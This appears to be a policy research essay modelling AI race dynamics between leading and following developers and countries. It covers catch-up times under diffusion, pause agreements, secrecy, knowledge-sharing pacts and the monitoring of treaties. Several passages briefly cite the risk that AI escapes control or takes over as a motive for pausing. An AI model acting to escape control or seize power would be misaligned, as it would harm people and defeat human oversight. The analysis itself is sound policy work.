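In the simple example, the leader gets 12 months instead of 6 only because diffusion shrinks in proportion to the gap. Gan's calibration cannot test this assumption because it fits two unknowns to two targets, which leaves no other target to check it against.

Suppose instead that the follower keeps gaining 4 a month from the leader until it draws level. This could happen if the halted leader's papers and products stayed available and the follower could absorb only so much each month. The follower would continue at 5 a month and catch up in 6 months, which is exactly the raw lead. If diffusion instead fades faster, in proportion to the square of the gap, because the easy lessons come first and the rest is unwritten know-how, the leader would have about 16.6 months. In all three cases the follower starts at the same speed and gets 80% of it from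 diffusion.

How a follower's gains are spread over time probably differs between channels. Distillation could continue at a steady rate for as long as the leader's best model is on sale and remains better than the follower's. News that an approach works helps only once, mostly at the beginning. A leader whose follower relies mainly on distillation should therefore expect a catch-up time closer to the raw lead, unless the leader also restricts access to its models.

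### Growing compute

The simple formula holds the follower's own research constant. Gan's full model assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A follower's research then doubles in speed every year from growing compute alone. If own research in the simple example grew at that rate, the follower would catch up in about 10 months instead of 12. (In a mutual pause, growing compute also shortens the time that the leader would have to respond if the follower secretly resumed.)

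Growing compute also helps the leader, because it restarts with far more compute than it had before the pause. By the paper's equations, a leader that pauses for the first 12 months and then returns to its usual research share would finish in month 23 instead of month 18, so the year's pause delays it by only about five months.

A leader that is overtaken can still finish first. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader waits for 36 months and the follower overtakes it. The leader then restarts with 64 times its original compute and finishes before the follower, in month 39.6. The follower had relied on diffusion, which ended when it took the lead, and on its own it advances at only 13% of the leader's pace. This leader could safely wait much longer than 12 months if the danger is that the follower finishes first, but 12 months is still the limit if the follower could use a temporary lead to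 do lasting harm.

Such a restart would shorten an 18-month takeoff to less than four months, leaving little time to notice and correct problems. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that if an international agreement collapsed, compute that nobody had been using for research could lead to a very fast takeoff.

The follower in these scenarios is very weak. The 13% is the pace it could manage with 1.7% of the leader's compute. This is why the leader in the full model can cut research to just under 1% of its own compute and stay ahead. Gan also tries stronger followers, each with the same six-month lag but less diffusion.

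| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research compared with the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 months |

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* discusses a scenario in which the US has about five times as much compute as China. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. Under the square-root rule, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would do research at about 45% of the leader's pace, and one with a fifteenth at about 26%. Those figures are close to the third and second rows, which suggests a catch-up time of 7 to 9 months instead of 12. The comparison is rough because it assumes that both sides use their compute equally well. Still, a 12-month catch-up time seems to require a follower whose own research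 is much less productive than its compute would suggest.

The safe minimum for the leader changes even more. To be sure of staying ahead of a follower with one fifth of its compute, the leader would have to keep about 10% of its compute in research, instead of just under 1%.

### A follower that reacts

Gan's simulations of a pause fix the follower's research programme in advance, but a real follower might see the leader stop and spend more. In the simple example, a follower that doubled its research as soon as the leader stopped would catch up in 8.2 months instead of 12. If it raised its research by two thirds, as a follower did in the earlier duopoly example when a much larger leader stopped, it would catch up in about 9 months.

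The follower's reaction also changes how far the leader can safely slow down. A leader moving at 2 stays ahead of a follower whose own research runs at 1. If the follower speeds up its research to 2.5 in response, it will eventually overtake the leader. A leader that slows to just above the follower's current research speed is therefore relying on the follower not to speed up.

Under the square-root rule, a rise of two thirds would need almost three times as much compute, and doubling would need four times as much. A follower that is short of chips could not easily buy that much. But a government could assemble it by combining projects, since a country's chips are usually spread across many companies and uses. A halt by the leader might give China a reason to concentrate its compute, and the AI Futures Project argues that China could catch up or take the lead if it did this better than the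 US does.

The follower might also do less research if the leader slows down. The AI Futures Project hopes that China would copy American restraint because it too wants AI to develop safely. Gan models three equal labs whose research does not spread between them. When one lab almost stops, the other two cut the share of their compute they spend on research from 50% to 35%, though they could speed up instead if the prize for winning were smaller. It is unclear whether a country that had relied on the leader's work would respond the same way.

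*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a situation in which the leader prefers to pause, because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the follower still prefers to race. The leader's willingness to pause depends partly on its lead, which the follower reduces every month. Pausing may therefore stop making sense for the leader well before the follower catches up, and a follower that expects this has a reason to invest early.

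## Whose restraint decides the outcome

If a leading developer stops, followers lose only the help they got from that developer. It can therefore deter dependent followers on its own only if no other independent developer remains to help them.

### A leader, a runner-up and a copyist

Suppose L leads, M is three months behind it and F is six months behind it. L and M are independent developers that move at the same speed. F does no original research and takes six months to copy the best model available.

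L halts on 1 January, just after releasing a new model. M matches that model on 1 April and then goes further. F finishes copying L's model on 1 July, and from 1 October it has copies of M's better models. L's restraint delays F by three months, after which F advances as fast as before.

| Who halts in January | What F can learn from | Effect on F |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | L's new models | None |
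| M alone | L's new models | None |
| L alone | L's last model, then M's new ones | Loses three months |
| L and M | L's last model | Stops in July |

M's restraint has no effect on F if L continues, but once L has stopped, M decides whether F stops. A developer can therefore decide the outcome even if it has never taught a follower anything.

A follower that does some research of its own has the same lasting delay. In the earlier example, where a follower gets 80% of its speed from diffusion, L's halt would slow the follower for three months. Its speed would then recover as M pulled ahead, and it would end up three months behind its old schedule.

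M may also depend partly on L. If half of M's speed came from learning from L, M would take just over four months to catch up instead of three, and would then advance at half its old speed because it would have nobody left to learn from. F would slow down too. When a leader halts, the field eventually slows to the pace that the fastest remaining developer can manage through its own research. If M did no research of its own, L's halt would eventually stop both M and F.

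A rival that has not yet started can also wait for M, if it is willing to follow but not to go first. The more independent developers there are, the harder it is to leave such a rival without help. If three others each had a 50% chance of matching L's restraint, and they decided independently, there would be a one in eight chance that all three would match it.

Evidence that followers depend on a country's laboratories does not show that they depend on any particular one. For example, an April 2026 White House memorandum, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it*, describes "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill US frontier systems in general.

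Suppose a follower's model scores 10 with the outputs of three American companies, 9.5 with those of any two, and 4 with none. Each company could truthfully say that its withdrawal alone would lower the score by only 5%. If all three withdrew, the score would fall by 60%.

### One laboratory against a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates what one laboratory's restraint could achieve among three equals. At first, each puts 50% of its computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. One then cuts its share to 0.06%, the level that would give the three the highest combined payoff if all of them adopted it. The other two respond by cutting theirs to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A common rule holding all three to 0.06% would reduce it to 6%, so the lone laboratory achieves 27% of that reduction.

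| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one restrained | Catastrophe, common rule | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the fall to 57% comes directly from the one laboratory's restraint, not from deterring its rivals. Each laboratory produces a third of the danger, so if one nearly stopped and the others ignored it, the paper's equations would put the chance of catastrophe at about 61%. The rivals' response lowers it by only about four more points. Their move from 50% to 35% also delays them by only about two months, from 18 to 20, because research speed rises with the square root of compute. Under the common rule, everyone would take 69 months.

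The laboratories don't slow down further, because one that delays loses ground in the contest while its rivals get two thirds of the benefit of the lower risk. For the same reason, a voluntary pledge to adopt the coordinated level would not hold, since each laboratory would gain by breaking it.

Gan assumes the 50% starting point rather than deriving it, then sets the reward for arriving early so that three competing laboratories would choose it. With that setting, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. Each laboratory keeps 5% of its compute in safety research throughout, so a laboratory that holds back does not use its pause to make anyone else safer.

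The comparison depends less on the 75% figure than one might expect. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% and the rivals did not react, one laboratory's near-halt would lower it to about 18%. This reduction is roughly 31% of what a common rule would achieve.

The calculation leaves out spillovers, which could make one laboratory's restraint more effective because its rivals would lose some help. How much they lost would depend on whether the restrained laboratory knew anything the others did not. Suppose a rival gets 60% of its speed from its own research and 20% from each of two other laboratories. If those two never make the same discoveries, the rival slows by a fifth when one of them stops, but if they always do, it doesn't slow at all. In Gan's two-country model, diffusion runs only from a more advanced developer to a less advanced one, so three equally advanced laboratories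 would have no spillovers to lose at first.

Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger that its research added. But this result fixes only their average contribution. If one laboratory stopped, the other two would have reason to raise their contributions until the average recovered. One laboratory's restraint would then achieve nothing, although the race would already be slow. Real publication comes late, leaves much research private, and helps foreign rivals. With only partial publication, the 27% could be too high or too low.

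### What each actor controls

A follower's speed depends on how advanced the best developer is, how easily its knowledge spreads, and how much research the follower can do itself. Different actors control these three factors.

| Actor | What it can hold back | What continues without its help |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | Its own training, releases and papers | Every other laboratory's work |
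| All laboratories in the leading country | Nearly all new work at the frontier | Foreign research and new companies at home |
| The leading country's government | The same, plus exports of chips and access to data centres | Foreign research on chips already installed |
| The strongest rival | The main challenge to the leader | The leader's own programme |
| Publishers of open-weight models | New models that anyone can build on | Use of weights already downloaded |
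| Chip suppliers | Growth in a rival's own research | Learning from the leader |

In June 2026, Anthropic said a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions (Quartz, 2026). According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic added that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. OpenAI says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI. Both companies have a commercial reason to reject slowing down alone, but the three-laboratory calculation gives their position some support.

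A group of companies can act together without changing the pace of AI development. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because without such a limit each company still gains as much by speeding up. Companies that agreed on a pace among themselves might face questions under competition law.

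A government can impose restraint on companies that would not choose it. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could already require American companies to pace development, with almost no preparation. Nobody has tested that claim, but Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Those models were already finished, and it is easier to check that a company has withheld a finished model than that it has stopped training new ones.

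A government could also reduce the number of competitors. In Gan's model, two racing laboratories would put only 11% of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53% instead of 75%. This assumes that two laboratories moving at a given speed create as much danger in total as three would.

Publishers of open-weight models matter most if they do original research. A publisher that could continue without American laboratories would take the role of M and give its results to everyone. If it mainly distills American models, it only passes on their advances and would run out of new material when those laboratories stopped. Governments could try to act through the websites that distribute these models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* suggests that the US could require cloud providers, GitHub and Hugging Face to host foreign models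 only if they pass safety tests. This would restrict American users more easily than a foreign developer, which could get the files elsewhere.

*Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that Beijing was considering tighter controls on exports of its most advanced models. If it imposed them, followers in other countries would lose a source of models that no American decision could remove.

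Chip suppliers are unusual because they can slow an independent developer. In the earlier example, a follower whose own research ran at half speed would take about 16.5 months to catch a halted leader, instead of 12. But halving the follower's research speed would require cutting its compute by three-quarters, and the supplier can't take back chips it has already sold. The follower also may not want new ones. According to Lawfare, after the US government approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged its laboratories from buying it so that they would use Chinese chips.

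The article takes this as evidence that China is not racing at any cost. That seems right in the short run, but a country might also accept weaker chips now so that nobody can cut off its supply later. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US defence think tank, argues by contrast that because China is behind, it gains most by slowing everyone else while it speeds up, and that it would not enforce international agreements at home.

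### Should the laggard stop first?

*Pause from behind*, an online essay, argues that the losing side should be the first to stop. If it can't win, it may as well lose to a careful winner instead of a hurried one. Once the losing side pauses, the leader no longer has a reason to hurry and can use the time to reduce the risk that its AI escapes control.

The essay sets four conditions for the laggard:

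- It has no chance of finishing first at current speeds.
- The leader will not slow down enough, out of caution, to let the laggard overtake.
- The laggard would rather lose and survive than see AI take over.
- Whoever reaches a certain level of capability first will control the world, so second place is worth nothing extra.

The leader should respond with its own pause if it would notice the laggard restarting, if it could stay ahead by restarting too, and if no new method could let the laggard catch up in the meantime. Neither side has to believe the danger is great. The laggard doesn't have to expect a response either, because if it has nothing to lose by pausing, any chance of a response is reason enough to pause.

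That last claim is fragile. Suppose the laggard values winning at 1, losing safely at 0.5 and an AI takeover at 0. The chance of a takeover is 30%, whoever wins, and a pause by the leader would reduce it to 20%. If the laggard thinks there is an even chance that the leader will pause in response, its own pause is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. Racing is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 times its chance of winning, so it should race if it has more than about a 7% chance of winning. If it puts the chance of a response at only 10%, the threshold falls to about 1.4%, and few governments or companies could be so sure of defeat.

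The second condition is a problem for any leader that wants to pause first, because halting gives the laggard a chance to win and so removes the laggard's reason to pause while behind. The leader would do better to offer to pause only if the laggard does too. It could also make the conditions true by racing further ahead, but according to the essay, this would make the world more dangerous if the laggard did not stop.

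With more than two developers, the leader can relax only if all the others stop. In the example above, F's pause would not let L relax while M was only three months behind.

*Pause from behind* largely withdrew its argument in May 2026. It now carries a note saying that AI may not advance smoothly enough for this sequence to unfold, and that a short pause seems far from sufficient to make AI safe. A reader also objected that a superintelligence would have its own interests and would not simply belong to whoever built it, which weakens the assumption that the first country to finish would win anything.

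### When two states would choose a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the May 2026 model of a frontrunner and a laggard, gives the laggard some chance of winning. The two states choose simultaneously whether to race or pause. A win carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. A catastrophe causes each state a loss of C.

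Each state has two thresholds. It will pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W(1 − 1/m)q / 0.15 − 1

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ 0.85W(m − 1)q / 0.15 − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and m is the factor by which a state's odds of winning rise if it races while the other pauses. In the paper's case of well-informed enemies, W is 1 and m is about 4.5. The table applies the formulas to a frontrunner with a slight lead and to one with a clear lead.

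| Lowest C at which a state pauses | Frontrunner's chance 73% | Frontrunner's chance 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | 0.4 | Any |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Frontrunner, if the laggard races | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner races | 13.4 | 16.4 |

With the slight lead, both states race if C is below 2.8, and both pause if it is above 4.3. Between those values, either outcome is stable, and the result depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. With the clear lead, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races if C is between 1.4 and 3.6. The paper calls this Subversion, and it is the clearest example of the overtaking argument.

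In both columns, the laggard needs to fear catastrophe more than the frontrunner does before it will join a mutual pause, so the laggard's fear determines whether a moratorium is stable. The weaker side has more reason to stop in *Pause from behind*, but there it moves first and may get a pause in return, while here neither state can respond to the other. The laggard's recklessness also causes harm here only if the laggard wins, so a very weak laggard loses almost nothing by racing.

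The model leaves out the possibility that a laggard slows down because the frontrunner has paused. Spillovers come up only as a possible benefit to the loser after the race. Losing the frontrunner's help would reduce m, the advantage of racing alone. If it halved m in the slight-lead case, the laggard would join a pause at a C of about 1.7 instead of 2.8. So if the copying argument is true, the frontrunner's pause would slow the follower directly and also make a moratorium easier to agree on.

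The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, argues that states increasingly see loss of control as costly. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its partners. If China is the laggard, its leaders' view of the danger matters more, and the paper offers little evidence about that. It also predicts that a moratorium would be harder to sustain with more than two players.

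### How to find the decisive actor

To find whose restraint matters, an analyst can list every developer that is ahead of the follower and whose work the follower can learn from. The analyst then estimates how fast each would advance if all the others stopped, and crosses off any that would barely advance, because they mainly pass on others' progress. The next step is to remove the developer that is considering restraint. If another remains that is almost as advanced and almost as fast, restraint gains only the few months between them. In that case, the analyst keeps removing developers until the pace drops, and looks for someone who can hold all the removed developers to restraint.

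Without Anthropic, a Chinese follower in 2026 would still have OpenAI and Google to follow, so little would change. Without any of the leading American laboratories, the best Chinese developers would have only their own research, which might run at 13% to 45% of the American pace, according to the rough estimates discussed earlier. The outcome therefore depends on whether the American laboratories hold back together, and the US government is best placed to bind them.

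That answer holds for a slowdown, or for a halt of less than about 7 to 12 months. In a longer halt, Chinese developers could catch up, and China's choice would then also decide the outcome. Anthropic's demand for agreement across several countries is reasonable for a long pause but more than a short one needs.

People often mistakenly treat a country as one player. Gan's two-country model makes this simplification deliberately, with every laboratory in the leading country pausing together, so a company can't cite the benefits of that pause as a reason to pause alone. People make the same mistake when they speak of China's response. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI are separate companies that depend on American work to different degrees, so one might stop where another would carry on.

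Followers can also learn from developers other than the current leader, and the leader changes often and differs between fields. Asia Society reports that in video generation, models from the Chinese companies Kuaishou and ByteDance significantly outperform those of OpenAI and Google in independent tests. A follower working on video could learn more from Chinese developers, so an American halt would withhold little from it.

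## What a leader can add to restraint: secrecy, sharing and the threat to resume

A follower with its own research programme may have little reason to stop just because the leader has. The leader can try to change that by hiding what it knows, by trading some of its knowledge for the follower's restraint, or by warning that it will resume if the follower advances. These measures can conflict. For instance, a rival that can't see the leader's work may not be able to tell that the leader has stopped.

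### How much time secrecy buys

A leader can withhold papers, guard its model weights against theft and restrict who may use its best models. All of these lower the diffusion rate, the share of the gap that a follower closes each month. Gan calculates that if the leader halts, lowering the diffusion rate by 1% delays catch-up by about 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. Lowering the follower's own research by 1%, perhaps by restricting its chips, delays catch-up by about 1% of the raw lead.

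With a raw lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12, a 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. Secrecy achieves less against a more independent follower. If only half of the follower's speed comes from diffusion, the catch-up time is 8.3 months, and a 10% cut in diffusion adds about a week, while a 10% cut in the follower's own research still adds 0.6 months.

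In Gan's full model, which allows for growing compute, halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. If the leader halved diffusion and used all the extra time for safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29% to 18%, assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger. The calculation leaves out the drawbacks of secrecy and whether it is feasible. A company that restricts access to its best model loses customers, and it may still be unable to hide that the model works.

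Hiding safety research would defeat the purpose of restraint. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it finishes, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

### Does secrecy make followers independent?

A follower that loses access to the leader's work may learn to manage without it, and the leader's later restraint would then affect the follower less. This is an inference rather than a published result, but it can be tested with the diffusion law from the earlier example. The leader moves at a speed of 5, the follower's own research runs at a speed of 1, and the follower closes 13.3% of a gap of 30 each month.

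Suppose secrecy halves the diffusion rate. The follower's speed drops from 5 to 3, and the share that comes from diffusion drops from 80% to 67%, so at first the follower depends less on the leader. But the leader now pulls away, and a wider gap gives the follower more to learn. The gap settles at 60, where the follower again moves at 5 and gets 80% of its speed from the leader. Once the gap has settled, diffusion must supply the difference between the leader's speed and the speed of the follower's own research, whatever the diffusion rate is.

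Secrecy alone therefore doesn't make this follower more independent in the long run. For that, the follower has to respond by doing more research.

| | No secrecy | Secrecy, follower's research unchanged | Secrecy, follower doubles its research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap once it settles | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Share of follower's speed from diffusion | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Catch-up time if the leader halts | 12.1 months | 24.1 months | 13.7 months |
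| Slowest speed at which the leader stays ahead | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the follower doubles its own research, secrecy adds less than two months to the catch-up time. The leader is also less able to slow the race, because it must now keep at least two fifths of its speed to stay ahead, up from one fifth before. If the follower multiplied its research by more than about 2.2, the leader would have less time than it had without secrecy.

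A smaller response seems more likely. In the duopoly example, firms did 50% more research of their own when the spillover was 0.2 instead of 0.8. If followers responded that much here, they would catch up in about 18 months, so secrecy would still have been worthwhile. But followers may respond more strongly if their government pays for the extra research.

If the leader becomes secretive only on the day it halts, it gets 16.5 months instead of 24.1, because the gap has had no time to widen. In this example, the gap takes about 10 months to grow halfway to its new level.

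### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also offer knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

In the model, two states can research AI. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits, such as better products or logistics, and has some chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race with one winner. Research also causes accidents that harm both states. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader has already tested what it shares, which spares the laggard from repeating its accidents. If either state breaks the pact, both return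 permanently to competing.

The size of the gap matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each state values winning the race at 100 more than losing it. Sharing would leave the leader worse off by 10, and the pact is worth 30 to the laggard, including the research spending it saves. The leader will share only if the laggard would otherwise have more than a 10% chance of winning, and the laggard will accept only if that chance is below 30%. The pact therefore fails if the laggard is too far behind or too close.

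Higher stakes can make a pact easier to reach. If the penalty for losing were only 20, the leader would share only with a rival that had more than a 50% chance of winning, which no laggard has. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the pact works only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one, the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more, the leader prefers not to share. When they reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the pact fails at every gap.

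The gap doesn't always need to be in a middle range. If the ordinary benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a pact. A leader that badly fears the laggard's accidents may share no matter how far ahead it is. If the ordinary benefits are very large, no gap prevents a race.

If the leader pays the laggard a single large sum to stop racing, the laggard could take the money and carry on. With regular payments, the leader's advantage grows while the laggard stands still, until the laggard can no longer threaten to return and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that expects this refuses the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to return, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the pact. Payments work in some cases where sharing doesn't, but sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough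 is still far off.

The argument assumes that a laggard could restart its research at full strength after years without doing any. If research skill fades without use, as Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity implies, the laggard's threat to resume would weaken too, even though its knowledge kept pace with the leader's. The leader might then stop sharing for the same reason it would stop paying. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real pact could let the laggard do research in related areas, which might maintain its skills but would also make cheating easier.

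The pact can sometimes hold even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research. A laggard that cheats can't use its discoveries without revealing that it cheated, and an accident would also expose it. It would be paying for research while the leader was still supplying technology. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the breakthrough is likely to be many years away or if accidents are costly.

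If instead the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one on a fixed schedule, and the laggard can treat a missed delivery as a breach. An honest leader that has a run of bad luck may have nothing left to share, which could start a race by mistake. Both versions hold only for some values of the costs and benefits, and in each, only one side is unable to see the other. The paper doesn't cover a pact in which neither side can check on the other.

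Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. States without nuclear weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. According to a 1958 American estimate, several of these states could have built weapons within a decade, and they insisted on something in return. The final 1968 text commits members to sharing civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager argue that the nuclear powers agreed to this because some of the other states were close to building a bomb, and that most of those states accepted because they were not too close.

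The treaty's record gives the idea only moderate support. About 40 states could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but protection by nuclear-armed allies also explains some of that restraint. The historian Dane Swango denies that the United States was committed to providing assistance when it ratified the treaty. One study finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely, but it and others also find that states which receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to pursue weapons. Sharing AI advances would carry the same risk, because ordinary advances and dangerous ones draw on much of the same knowledge.

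The pact also restrains only the laggard. In the model, the leader keeps its usual pace, and accidents become rarer because only one state is doing research. A leader that no longer feared being overtaken might slow down, but Stafford and Trager do not model that choice.

### If every laboratory published everything

In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader shares old discoveries and keeps its lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers the opposite extreme, in which every laboratory publishes every capability finding immediately. In that case, publication slows the three laboratories to the pace a common rule would set.

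The reason lies in what a laboratory gains by arriving a month earlier. It gets its earnings sooner, which is worth 0.25% of their value, and it improves its chance of winning the prize, which is worth another 2.5% in the paper's baseline. But a laboratory that delays alone removes only a third of the danger that would disappear if all three delayed. It therefore slows down only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the danger by at least three times its own gain, or about 8.3%. (This figure refers to the accumulated rate of danger, not to percentage points of probability.)

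Publication removes the 2.5%, because a finding that everyone has gives no one a head start. It also removes the multiplication by three, because one laboratory's research now moves all three forward together, so the danger it adds and the time it saves shrink in the same proportion. The threshold falls to 0.25%, and the laboratories cut their research share to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule. If they stopped competing for the prize but kept their findings private, they would cut it only to 0.33%.

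Any delay in publishing would bring back part of the contest. A six-month delay would give a laboratory a head start that, in the paper's calibration, raises its odds of beating each rival by more than half.

Foreign rivals are a bigger problem. In the diffusion example, publication that doubled the follower's diffusion rate would eventually cut its catch-up time from 12 months to 6. In Gan's two-country model, a national industry that slowed to a research share of 0.06% would lose its lead after about 13.6 months, even without extra publication. Complete openness could therefore slow a group of laboratories that had no outside rival, but it is a poor choice for a country trying to stay ahead of a foreign rival.

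### The threat to resume

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. One way to enforce a pause is for each side to resume work if the other advances.

Gan models this as a game between two countries, with the leader's payoff given first.

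| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without a way to respond, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 1.0. If the leader can threaten to resume and does so when the follower advances openly, the follower gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it could get by pausing. It can get 3.2 only by advancing secretly and not being caught in time.

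The threat works only if the leader would carry it out. If the leader discovers that the follower has advanced, it gets a payoff of 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by waiting, so it resumes. These payoffs rest on assumed values. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and control over the outcome is worth another 4, which they split equally unless only one advances, in which case it gets all 4. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do.

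The threat to resume is less credible when the leader thinks a race would be extremely dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race were above about 53%, with everything else unchanged, the leader would do better to keep waiting even after catching the follower breaking the agreement. Gan's takeoff simulation puts that chance at 80%. When the simulated risks replace the assumed ones, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made a race easier to survive, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

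With the original payoffs, the follower will keep to the agreement if it is likely enough to be caught. If d is the chance that monitoring finds a secret advance in time, the follower complies when

3.2(1 − d) + 1.0d ≤ 2.5

which requires d to be at least 32%. At the start of the pause, the leader has the follower's whole catch-up time of 12 months in which to discover the advance. Monitoring that would take 31 months on average to find it is enough to give a 32% chance within those 12.

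This is a low standard. It deters cheating, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that figure to 10% would require monitoring six times as intensive. At the cost Gan assumes, each country would then pay about 5.2 for monitoring but gain only 1.5 from cooperating.

### Why the agreement runs out

Just enough monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 at the start, leaving 1.64, which is better than the 1.0 it would get from racing. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause. After 24 months they have 16 times as much compute, and by the square-root rule the follower's own research would run four times as fast if it restarted. The visible gap has not changed, but the follower could now close it much sooner. The leader would have less time to notice a restart, so monitoring has to be more intensive.

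| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months, the payoff from cooperating falls to 1.0. After that, enough monitoring is still possible, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

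Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the date can move.

| Change | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and can verify it | 25.5 |
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's speed instead of 81%, with the same 6-month lag | 8.0 |
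| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

Fast-growing compute ends the agreement early, which suggests that a pause would last longer if it also limited new chips. The row with 61% diffusion is relevant to the earlier question about secrecy. Access limits could also shorten any later agreement with a follower if they lead it to build up its own research, but they give the leader more time to react to cheating if they lower diffusion without that response.

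The AI Futures Project has proposed a US–China pause from 2035 to 2040. That is 60 months, about three times as long as the agreement in Gan's game holds, so the pause would need much cheaper monitoring or other safeguards. But the game's payoffs are invented, and Gan presents the dates as conditional on them, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The game also counts being overtaken during the pause as a lasting defeat, although in the same simulation the leader could restart and still finish first. Even when the agreement can hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so two countries that expect each other to cheat will both race.

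### Slow news and low trust

A rival may also stop without being threatened, because it fears the technology. *Racing to Ruin* shows how this depends on what the rivals can see. In its model, two firms advance until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology and ends once both have stopped. Each firm then keeps earning from what it has already built.

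At first, the profit a firm gains from an extra step outweighs the added danger, so both firms continue. Eventually they reach a point where either would choose to stop if the other had. When each can immediately see what the other does, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm level with its rival raises its profits at a rate of 0.8 by advancing, with 0.3 from a better product and 0.5 from taking customers. The rate of disaster starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 per unit of time. It reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 units, so neither firm advances beyond that point. A firm whose rival had never started would stop after about 1.9 units. Under competition, development therefore stops somewhere between these two points.

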